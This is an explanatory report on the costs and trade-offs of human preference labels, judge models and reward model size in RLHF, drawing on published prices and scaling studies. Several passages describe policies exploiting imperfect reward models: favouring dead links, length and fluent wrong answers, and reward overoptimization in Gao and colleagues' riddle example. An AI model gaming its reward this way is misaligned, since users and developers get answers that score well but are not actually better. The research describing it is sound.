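# Spending on human preference labels versus larger judge models

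## What are human labels, reward models and judges, and what does the money buy?

Companies train AI assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular habit of answering questions well. Later stages, known as post-training, shape how it responds. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like those they marked. Developers pay for the comparisons, for the models that learn from them, and for the models that increasingly make the comparisons in people's place. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose among these, and the right choice depends on what limits the trained model.

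### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The developer has the model write two responses. Response A recommends blotting with cold water and a little white vinegar, and response B recommends scrubbing with bleach, which ruins wool. An annotator, someone paid to compare responses, reads both and picks A, and that recorded choice is one human label.

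*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. They could indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain either-or choices.

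*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them: telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The drawback is that a label is only relative. If both responses about the carpet were wrong, the annotator would still pick one, and the label would not show that both were wrong.

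No developer can pay people to compare every response that a model will ever write, so the next step is to generalise from the labels. The developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives A the score r_A and B the score r_B, then

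P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the carpet responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability.

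To fit the reward model, the training program uses this formula to calculate the probability that the model gave to the person's choice in each labelled pair. The penalty for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability. The annotator chose A, so the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she had chosen B, it would have been −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the labelled pairs. The same parameters score every prompt, so if the model learns from the carpet example to give lower scores to advice that damages the user's property, it can also do so for questions about leather shoes or varnished tables.

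The language model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It now writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. People no longer judge the responses at this stage, so their labels affect the policy only through the reward model. Training the policy too far against an imperfect reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

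One shortcut is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Another is direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

A judge is a language model that compares or grades responses. To compare two responses, the developer gives it written instructions, the user's question and both responses, much as one would brief a human annotator. The judge returns a verdict, often after some written reasoning. It can label pairs for training, grade the policy's responses during training, or evaluate the finished model. The pairs it labels for training are synthetic preference data. Models usually write the responses too, in which case no person is involved in any single comparison.

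### The four purchases

The first option is to buy more human labels. This gives the reward model more comparisons to learn from, without changing the type of annotator, the instructions or the choice of reward model. More labels cover more kinds of prompt and give a more precise estimate of what the annotators prefer. However, Lambert notes that preference data works best when the responses come from the current policy or a closely related model, so labels lose some of their value as the policy changes.

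A larger reward model has more capacity to learn from labels, and a larger judge has more capacity to apply instructions. A small reward model may learn that people like clear, polite answers but still be unable to detect a wrong sum. More labels on arithmetic questions will not help much if it cannot follow the arithmetic. A developer pays for a label once, but pays for a larger reward model each time it scores a response, and training a policy takes many scores.

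Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human or Synthetic?* that human and synthetic preference data differ substantially in cost per example, yet earlier comparisons typically held the number of examples fixed. Those comparisons show which kind of label is better, but a developer with a budget needs to know whether $100 is better spent on human or synthetic labels. The cheaper synthetic labels can be biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats people and the judge as two mechanisms, each with its own probability of preferring the first response to the second, and defines bias as any gap between those probabilities. If 80% of people would choose the first response and the judge chooses it 65% of the time, the judge is biased on that pair, and having it label more pairs does not remove the bias.

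Finally, a developer can pay for better annotators, either by hiring experts instead of crowdworkers or by giving the same people clearer instructions, more time and some training. This changes the accuracy of each label and normally raises its price, so a fixed budget buys fewer labels.

A developer who switches from human labels to a judge model usually gets cheaper labels, more of them, and a different level of accuracy all at once. This is one reason it is hard to say afterwards which change made the difference.

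### Random and systematic error

Whether more labels help depends a great deal on what is wrong with the labels one already has.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who gets tired and starts clicking without reading as someone who judges a pair carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise flips a coin. If careful readers would choose response A 80% of the time, and a quarter of all labels are coin flips, A will win 72.5% of the labels (three quarters of 80%, plus a quarter of 50%). The coin flips narrow A's lead but cannot reverse it. With 100 labels, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed share and 72.5%, is about 4.5 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, it is under half a point. Random error like this varies from case to case and averages out as labels accumulate, but halving it takes four times as many labels. A developer who knows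 how often annotators flip coins can also correct for the narrowed lead.

Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they report that the workers often preferred responses containing links that led nowhere. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same workers, under the same instructions, would give a more precise estimate of how much people like the look of a source. The reward model would learn to score links highly, and the policy would learn to supply them whether or not they worked. This error is systematic, meaning it goes in the same direction each time, so buying more labels does not remove it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other systematic errors: long answers look more helpful than they are, and fluent wrong answers are preferred to halting correct ones.

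Even a small lean can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case in which a condition shared by annotators raises the rate at which they prefer one of two equally good responses from 50% to 53%. Nobody would spot this shift by reading individual labels. In the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, which a reward model will learn. Training then rewards the policy for producing the favoured kind of response every time.

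Whether more labels correct an error depends partly on who gives them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes momentary lapses, stable differences between annotators, and items that are hard for everybody. In one of its examples, an annotator without medical training marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false. She will give the same answer tomorrow, so asking her again doesn't help. Asking other people does, as long as they don't share her misconception. If the item itself is misleading, all the annotators may get it wrong.

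This is a problem for synthetic preference data. A hundred thousand labels from one judge resemble a hundred thousand labels from one annotator, and any leanings the judge has will affect all of them. A larger reward model does not fix this, since it may learn the annotators' leanings more faithfully.

A trusted point of comparison does help. Researchers who study diet face the same difficulty, because people misreport what they eat. *Types of Measurement Error*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, advises that averaging repeated reports reduces random error, but that systematic error calls for a reference instrument, a measure that researchers can assume is unbiased. For preference labels, the nearest equivalent is a modest set of careful labels from experts or from people with time to check. The developer can compare the cheap labels against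 this set to measure their bias and correct for it.

Some tasks have no single right answer, although the discussion so far assumes one. For example, one user may want a detailed reply that another finds tedious. Chew and colleagues extend their framework to tasks where each annotator has their own true answer. In those tasks, disagreement reflects real differences between people, and using better annotators or more of them won't remove it.

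### Where the next dollar should go

The rule for dividing the budget, taken from ordinary economics, is to spend each additional dollar where it adds the most, until the last dollar spent on each purchase adds the same amount. HealthKnowledge's *Marginal Analysis*, a teaching text on health economics, applies this rule to health services, where the last pound spent on each treatment should produce the same health gain.

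It is easy to get this wrong by looking at averages. Imagine a developer who has spent $10,000 on human labels and gained 10 points of quality on some scale, and $5,000 on a larger reward model and gained 2 points. Labels have returned 1 point per $1,000 and the reward model 0.4, so labels look like the better buy. But suppose most of the gain from labels came early, and another $1,000 of them would add only 0.1 points, while another $1,000 on the reward model would add 0.3. Then the next $1,000 belongs to the reward model, even though its average return is less than half as high. (The figures are invented.)

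Two things complicate the rule in practice. First, the value of each purchase depends on the others. A larger reward model may be worth little with a few hundred labels and a lot with a hundred thousand, so a marginal return measured at one mix of spending may not hold at another. Second, vendors sell human labels in contracts that run for weeks, and reward models come in a few sizes, so a developer often has to compare whole packages instead of shifting spending a dollar at a time.

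### What the studies measure in place of alignment

Applying the rule also requires a measure of what each dollar adds. Developers would like to measure alignment, roughly whether the model does what people want and would still want on reflection. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers rely on three stand-ins.

Reward model accuracy is the share of comparisons, kept out of training, in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Measuring it takes little compute because it requires no policy training. For the same reason, it doesn't capture what happens when a policy trains against the reward model and begins to write responses unlike those in the test. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. The measure also treats the annotators' choices as correct, so a reward model scores higher if it has learned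 their tendency to favor responses with dead links.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which people or a judge prefer the model's response to a reference response, often one from an earlier model. Some researchers convert it to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a win rate of 73% corresponds to a lead of about 174 points. Win rate tests the trained policy itself, which makes it the more informative of the two measures. But it depends on the choice of reference, and it leaves out anything the person or judge fails to notice, such as a confident falsehood. It can also overstate the value of synthetic data if the same judge labelled the training pairs and decides the winners, because a policy that has learned the judge's preferences will score well for that reason alone.

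Gold reward is the score from a large, fixed reward model that replaces human judgment as the standard of correctness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used such a "gold" model because they needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, and could then score the resulting policy with the gold model at any time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Experiments of this kind can cheaply vary the number of labels and the size of the reward model over wide ranges, but they leave out most of the faults of human labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so their labels contained no random error. Aouad and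 colleagues add random error in part of their work by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither design includes systematic error, because the model that supplies the labels also defines what counts as correct, so these experiments are little help to a developer deciding whether to pay for better annotators.

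## What does each kind of feedback cost?

Published prices for one human comparison of two responses range from $0.10 to about $1.55 for crowdworkers, and a comparison by a well-paid professional can cost more than $100. A comparison by a judge model costs between $0.001 and $0.06. These figures come from different years and different tasks, and some rest on a few lines of arithmetic in an appendix.

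### Where the published prices come from

In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google priced human and AI labels for a summarization task in which the labeller reads a Reddit post and picks the better of two summaries (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024). They took the human price from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit at the midpoint. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one human label would cost about $0.67.

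The researchers estimated the judge's cost from the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The prompt was 830 tokens long and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, so one verdict cost just under 3 cents. Judges tend to favour a response for its position, so the researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, which brought the total to about 6 cents. Nobody paid the human-label price or the judge price in the experiments, which used human labels from existing datasets and one of Google's own models as the judge.

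*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports prices from the Chinese internet company Tencent. Three annotators labelled each pair for ¥6.3 in total, or ¥2.1 per human label (about $0.29 at the time). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ranked nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32, which covers 36 pairs at under ¥0.01 each, roughly a tenth of a US cent. The paper puts the human cost of the same job at about ¥150 per prompt, but 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227, so the true human price may be nearer ¥4 per pair. Only 59% of the judge's labels passed a human check. A version that first checked final answers to maths and multiple-choice questions reached 68% and cost ¥0.35 per prompt.

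Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. Their team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair and could check facts with search engines and language models. Some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay, which helps explain the low price. At five minutes a pair, $0.70 is $8.40 an hour. Their sample budget assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a judge that sees human-labelled examples, and $0.01 per pair for automatic filtering in bulk.

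The most recent prices come from Banerjee and colleagues, who in November 2026 put a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at $0.0102 for helpfulness or $0.0194 for summarization. The human price is based on a 2022 report by Ganguli and colleagues, who paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to make a model misbehave in conversation. Dividing that total by the roughly 45,000 samples in the public dataset gives about $1.30, the figure Banerjee and colleagues used. Dividing by the 39,000 samples in the 2022 paper gives about $1.55.

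The $1.30 figure is a rough guide at best, because trying to provoke a model is a different job from choosing between two finished responses. Banerjee and colleagues also apply it to every human dataset in their study, although the examples differ greatly in length. Examples in HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators following detailed guidelines, average 1,052 tokens, against 180 in Anthropic's dataset. Under the per-word pricing that Lee and colleagues used, the HelpSteer3 examples would cost several times as much. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held at any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow compared with the roughly sixfold difference in length.

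Their synthetic price is firmer, because they counted the tokens. For the helpfulness data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the conversations and the candidate responses. It read 273 million tokens and wrote 24 million, which cost $15.56 at July 2026 rates for a model of that size. A 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the responses in 105,882 pairs:

- 958 million tokens read, at $0.29 per million: about $278
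- 1,313 million tokens written, at $0.59 per million: about $775

The whole bill was $1,068.23. After dropping ties the researchers had 105,128 pairs, at $0.0102 each.

Judging accounts for 98.5% of that cost and 99.4% of the summarization cost. The judge voted 32 times on every pair, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the majority decided. Each vote cost about $0.0003. A developer using one vote per pair would pay about $0.0005 per pair, including writing the responses, less than a twentieth of the published price.

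| Date of prices | Source | Human price per pair | Judge price per pair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | List prices; two GPT-4 verdicts |
| 2024 | Li and colleagues | ¥6.3 (three labels) | About ¥0.009 | Tencent's costs; GPT-3.5 |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | $0.01–0.05 (assumed) | The team's own estimate |
| 2022 (human), 2026 (judge) | Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.0102 or $0.0194 | Crowdwork total divided by samples; token counts, 32 votes |

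A human label cost about 11 times as much as a judge model's in the 2023 estimate, and 67 to 127 times as much in the 2026 one. Cheaper models account for most of the change. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and Qwen-3-32B cost a hundredth of that in 2026. The price per pair fell much less, by a factor of three to six, because Banerjee and colleagues spent most of the saving on extra votes and longer reasoning (nearly 400 tokens per vote on the helpfulness data, compared with 61). Judge prices go out of date quickly. Groq, whose rates they used, has already removed the models they used from its price list.

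### What experts charge

Most of these prices are for work that a careful reader without special training can do. Developers increasingly hire professionals to judge contracts, diagnoses and software. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

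Most offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers nearly 4,000 openings that listed an hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median in mathematics and science was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, the vendor Surge AI advertised a median of $300, and Volga Partners advertised $24. Some of that gap must come from grouping very different jobs together, but even within law the vendors' medians ranged from $20 to $141, counting roles in all countries. A developer who budgets for "expert labels" without specifying the type of expert could be off by a factor of ten.

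The price per label is the hourly rate multiplied by the time a comparison takes. A 15-minute comparison costs $100 in pay at $400 an hour and $22.50 at $90 an hour.

Developers pay more than the experts receive, because most of this work goes through vendors that recruit and manage them. The figures here for Mercor, one of the largest vendors, come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information, which obtained a financial document from the company. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a dollar of expert pay costs the developer about $1.50, and the attorney's comparison costs about $150. The same money would buy 115 crowdworker labels at $1.30 each, or nearly 15,000 synthetic ones at $0.0102. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the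 company expects 46% next year. It attributes the expected rise to scale and a different mix of business, so developers won't necessarily pay more for the same hour.

The market for human data is growing fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI assistants. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. In November its chief executive announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Its older rival Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier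 LLMs*.

Only part of this money pays for comparisons. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who work for Mercor, describes a project in which several hundred of them wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Some weeks earlier, one of the workers had been led to Mercor's site by an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task would cost the developer about $200, including the vendor's share. A judge can apply the finished list to any number of responses, so although $200 would be far too much for one label, the fair comparison is with the cost of all the labels that the list replaces.

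### Human data against compute

Zhu and Kang argue that human data already costs more than compute. They calculate that the main labelling companies' combined 2024 revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the revenue includes sales for any purpose, while the computing cost excludes the research before each final run and the construction of data centres. They also cite SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, which was trained with $360 of computing and 600 annotations. Assuming $100 per annotation, they estimate that the annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

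The result reverses when compute is counted more broadly. In *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a post on a recruiting company's blog, Lu (2025) cites *Time* magazine for an estimate that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. The research group Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025. If Anthropic's spending on human data was typical, it was about a quarter of its spending on that compute.

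Spending on compute has grown faster since. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent about $8.9 billion of that in the first half of 2026. Mercor's sales to all model developers, including Anthropic, came to about $560 million in that half, or 6% of Anthropic's compute bill. The comparison is loose because Mercor has several rivals and Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving its users. A large laboratory spends far more on compute than on labels, but a small team that fine-tunes an existing model can easily spend most of its budget on labels.

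### One-off and recurring costs

A developer pays for a human label once, no matter how many responses the reward model later scores. The same is true of synthetic preference data if the judge labels a fixed set of pairs and a reward model learns from them. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, paid their $1,068 once.

Costs change when the judge grades responses during training. Lee and colleagues tested this method, which they called direct-RLAIF. The judge scores every response from 1 to 10, and the policy trains directly on those scores, without a reward model. To save on computing, the researchers used the smallest model in their model family as the judge.

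A developer could buy 10,000 human labels at $1.30 each, for $13,000, or have a judge model mark every response. If each mark costs $0.01, about the price of 32 votes from Qwen-3-32B, the judge becomes more expensive than the labels after 1.3 million responses.

Lee and colleagues trained their summarization policy on about 117,000 Reddit posts, making eight passes over them. If the policy wrote one summary per post on each pass, the judge would score 935,000 responses for $9,350, which is still less than the labels cost. However, many training methods have the policy write several responses to each prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. With four summaries per post on each pass, the judge would score 3.74 million responses for $37,400, nearly three times the cost of the labels.

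A reward model also costs money to run, but it only has to read each response and return a number. At the July 2026 rate of $0.05 per million tokens for reading with an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring all 3.74 million responses, at 300 tokens each, would cost about $56. If the price rises in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter reward model would cost about $490. In this example, moving to the larger model costs less than buying 400 more human labels, not counting the computing needed to train it.

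The result depends heavily on the price of each mark. With one vote instead of 32, the judge would mark the same 3.74 million responses for about $1,200, and its bill would not reach $13,000 until the run had produced 42 million responses. Repeated runs make labels comparatively cheaper, because a developer who trains ten trial versions of the policy pays the judge's bill ten times but the label bill only once.

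Labels lose value as the policy changes, though. Lee and colleagues point out that a prompted judge avoids this problem because it was never trained on the older responses. For a developer who orders new labels for each version of the policy, labels are also a recurring cost.

Hiring and training are one-off costs for each annotator, so how much they add to the price per label depends on how long she stays. Two hours of paid training at $90 an hour add $1.80 to each label if she completes 100 labels, and $0.18 if she completes 1,000. One Mercor worker in 凤凰网's article did an interview with an AI system and signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her project stopped two days after she began and never resumed.

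### What the prices leave out

Banerjee and colleagues count only the annotators' pay. Lee and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the judge. Mercor's accounts show recruitment and management taking a third of the bill. If the same share applied to crowdwork, a $1.30 label would cost the developer $1.95.

Quality control adds to the cost. Tencent paid for three labels on every pair, which would come to $3.90 at $1.30 each. On the Mercor project, other workers reviewed each finished task. The price of a finished label also has to cover the time spent on discarded pairs. The Skywork team's annotators discarded a pair when they could not tell which response was better.

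Prices for synthetic feedback also leave out some costs, the largest of which is human work. The more accurate version of Tencent's judge needed a correct answer to each maths and multiple-choice question. Public datasets often include one, but otherwise a person has to write it, and the ¥0.35 does not cover that. Engineers also have to write the judge's instructions, test them against human labels, and repeat the test when the provider changes or withdraws the model. This work costs about the same for 1,000 pairs as for 100,000, so a very low price per pair can understate the cost for a developer who needs only a few thousand.

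None of these prices include the delay in getting human labels. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. At that pace, 10,000 labels take around a month. If the developer keeps training the policy in the meantime, the last labels will cover responses the policy no longer writes.

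## How much does a reward model gain from more labels, and how much from being larger?

In the training run priced above, a 70-billion-parameter reward model costs about $430 more to run than an 8-billion-parameter one, which is the cost of 330 human labels. To choose between more labels and a larger model, a developer needs to know how much each improves the reward model, and whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. Most of the evidence uses reward model accuracy as a proxy for alignment, some uses gold reward, and a little uses win rates decided by a judge.

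### An exchange rate between parameters and labels

In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked whether a developer should collect a larger dataset or train a larger model. They trained seven reward models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For their helpfulness labels, accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of human labels. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 labels, both logarithms are zero and the reward model agrees with the annotators 72% of the time.

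If the formula in the appendix uses natural logarithms, doubling the labels adds about 1 percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds about half a point. The appendix doesn't state the base, but it is probably natural, because another formula in the same paper has (log 10)/400 as about 1/174, which is true only of natural logarithms.

The trade-off between labels and parameters is the same whatever the base of the logarithm. Multiplying the parameters by ten adds 0.007 log 10. Multiplying the labels by x adds 0.015 log x, which is the same gain when x = 10^(7/15), or about 2.9. Making the reward model ten times as large therefore helps as much as collecting about 2.9 times as many labels. Matching the gain from ten times the labels takes about 140 times the parameters.

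The formula also gives the best way to split a budget if the cost of labels is proportional to their number and the cost of the reward model is proportional to its size. Spending 1% more on labels raises accuracy by about 0.015 percentage points, and spending 1% more on the reward model raises it by about 0.007. The last dollar spent on each adds the same accuracy when the developer spends $15 on labels for every $7 on the reward model, which puts 68% of the budget into labels. The split doesn't depend on prices, so if labels became half as expensive, the developer would spend the same amount on them and buy twice as many.

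At current prices the rule is hard to follow, because running a larger model costs so little. Under the rule, a developer who has paid $13,000 for 10,000 labels should spend about $6,100 on the reward model. But running a 70-billion-parameter model for the whole training run costs only $490, so spending $6,100 would take a model of nearly 900 billion parameters. By the formula, moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters is worth as much as having 2.75 times as many labels. The extra 17,500 labels would cost $22,750, while the larger model adds $430. These figures leave out the cost of training the reward model, which rises with both its size and the number of labels. A developer who trusted the formula would use the largest reward model available and spend the rest of the budget on labels.

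### Why the rate changes from task to task

There are two good reasons to be cautious about Bai and colleagues' estimate of how much accuracy improves with more labels. They trained each model on each label once and treated its accuracy partway through training as the accuracy it would have reached with fewer labels, instead of training a separate model for each number of labels. The models had also trained on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before they saw any human labels, which may have changed how much they could still learn from those labels.

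More seriously, the researchers found no simple formula when they repeated the exercise on summarization data in the same appendix. Accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be related to the summaries, which came from a 6-billion-parameter model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the original work on that task, trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human labels. Doubling the labels added about 1.1 points of accuracy, much as in the chat data, but doubling the model size added about 1.8 points, more than three times as much as in the chat data. At those rates, making the reward model ten times as large adds as much accuracy as collecting 43 times as many labels, and the best split puts only 38% of the money into labels. Perhaps size matters more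 for summaries because checking one against a long post takes reading ability that small models lack, while choosing the more pleasant chat response does not.

Both sets of figures rest on the assumption that doubling the labels helps a small model as much as a large one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, using models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. On all four, the larger models gained less from each doubling. The results also differed a great deal between datasets. With SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy rose by 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, and the models needed at least half the data to reach 95% of their final accuracy. Only 10% to 25% of the data was enough with HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons.

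Those figures come from test pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from many sources, Shen and colleagues found that more data often didn't help and sometimes made the models worse. Models trained on SafeRLHF did best on the safety questions at every dataset size, and training on 10,000 of its examples gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. At $1.30 each, the 130,000 extra labels would have cost $169,000. But they also note that the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, were still seeing gains at 2.9 million examples, so there is no general number at which more labels stop helping.

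The best recent evidence on size and data together comes from *WorldPM*, a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on three datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 preference pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on the smallest and largest datasets, corrected for the length and formatting of the responses. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare two models' responses.

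| Test | 7B model, 7,000 pairs | 7B model, 800,000 pairs | 72B model, 7,000 pairs | 72B model, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena users | 63.3% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| Correct answers to exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| Correct maths solutions (RM-Bench) | 70.7% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 87.8% |
| Harmless responses (RMB) | 72.7% | 62.9% | 69.4% | 60.5% |

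The small model trained on 800,000 pairs predicts users' choices better than the large model trained on 7,000, but the large model does better on exam questions. The exam result makes sense if telling a right answer from a wrong one depends mainly on what the model learned before preference training.

The maths results show how much the gains from more labels and a larger model can depend on each other. The larger model is only 2 points better with 7,000 pairs, but 11 points better with 800,000. On harmlessness, both models did about 9 or 10 points worse with the largest dataset. The three datasets differ in origin as well as size, and the safety preferences in the largest one evidently conflict with those used in the harmlessness test.

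These results don't show clearly how many extra labels match a given increase in model size, because the datasets are so different. The 7,000 pairs come from trained annotators following guidelines, while the 100,000 pairs (not in the table) are synthetic preference data.

### What extra data teaches

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on a single source, the StackExchange group of question-and-answer sites. They collected 15 million pairs of answers and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. Votes are not human labels in the sense used here, because nobody asked voters to compare the two answers, but they are free and plentiful. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

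Models of every size kept improving with more data on tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as ones with an inserted factual error. On tests with a correct answer, the largest model improved on all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. More data did not help models of any size on tests of what people or GPT-4 prefer.

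Style was part of the trouble with the preference tests. Early in training, the model had learned to favour longer answers. It was right 82% of the time when the longer answer was better, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one was. As training went on, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. Much of the later data therefore went into teaching the model when the longer answer is worse. If the people who label the test also favour long answers, a model that has stopped doing so will score no better on it, and may score worse. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on most of the preference tests, although more data still did not help.

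Free data of this kind can replace some labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained first on the votes and then on the 7,000 annotated pairs predicted 64.9% of Chatbot Arena users' choices. A model trained on the 100,000 synthetic pairs, without the votes, predicted 63.2%. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the feedback in real users' conversations, and they outscored 70-billion-parameter models on standard tests. The 8-billion-parameter version consistently beat the 4-billion one, so size still helped when the data was the same.

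### Overoptimization

Accuracy on test pairs does not capture overoptimization, because training a policy seeks out the responses that the reward model scores far too highly.

Gao and colleagues give an example of best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter reward model. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 responses, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge even though the gold reward was −0.34. Results on a single question are erratic, and with 30,000 responses it picked a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rises smoothly to a peak and then falls as the number of responses grows.

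To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the policy writes exactly as it did before, and it grows as the policy produces more responses that the starting policy would rarely have written. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R follows

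best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. In best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β doubles this maximum gain if α stays the same. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

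"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. The two coefficients of its fitted gold-reward curves, α and β, changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly moved and β fell, so a larger reward model mainly let the policy train further before quality began to drop. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clear rule as the number of labels changed, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra labels would give the same gain as a larger model.

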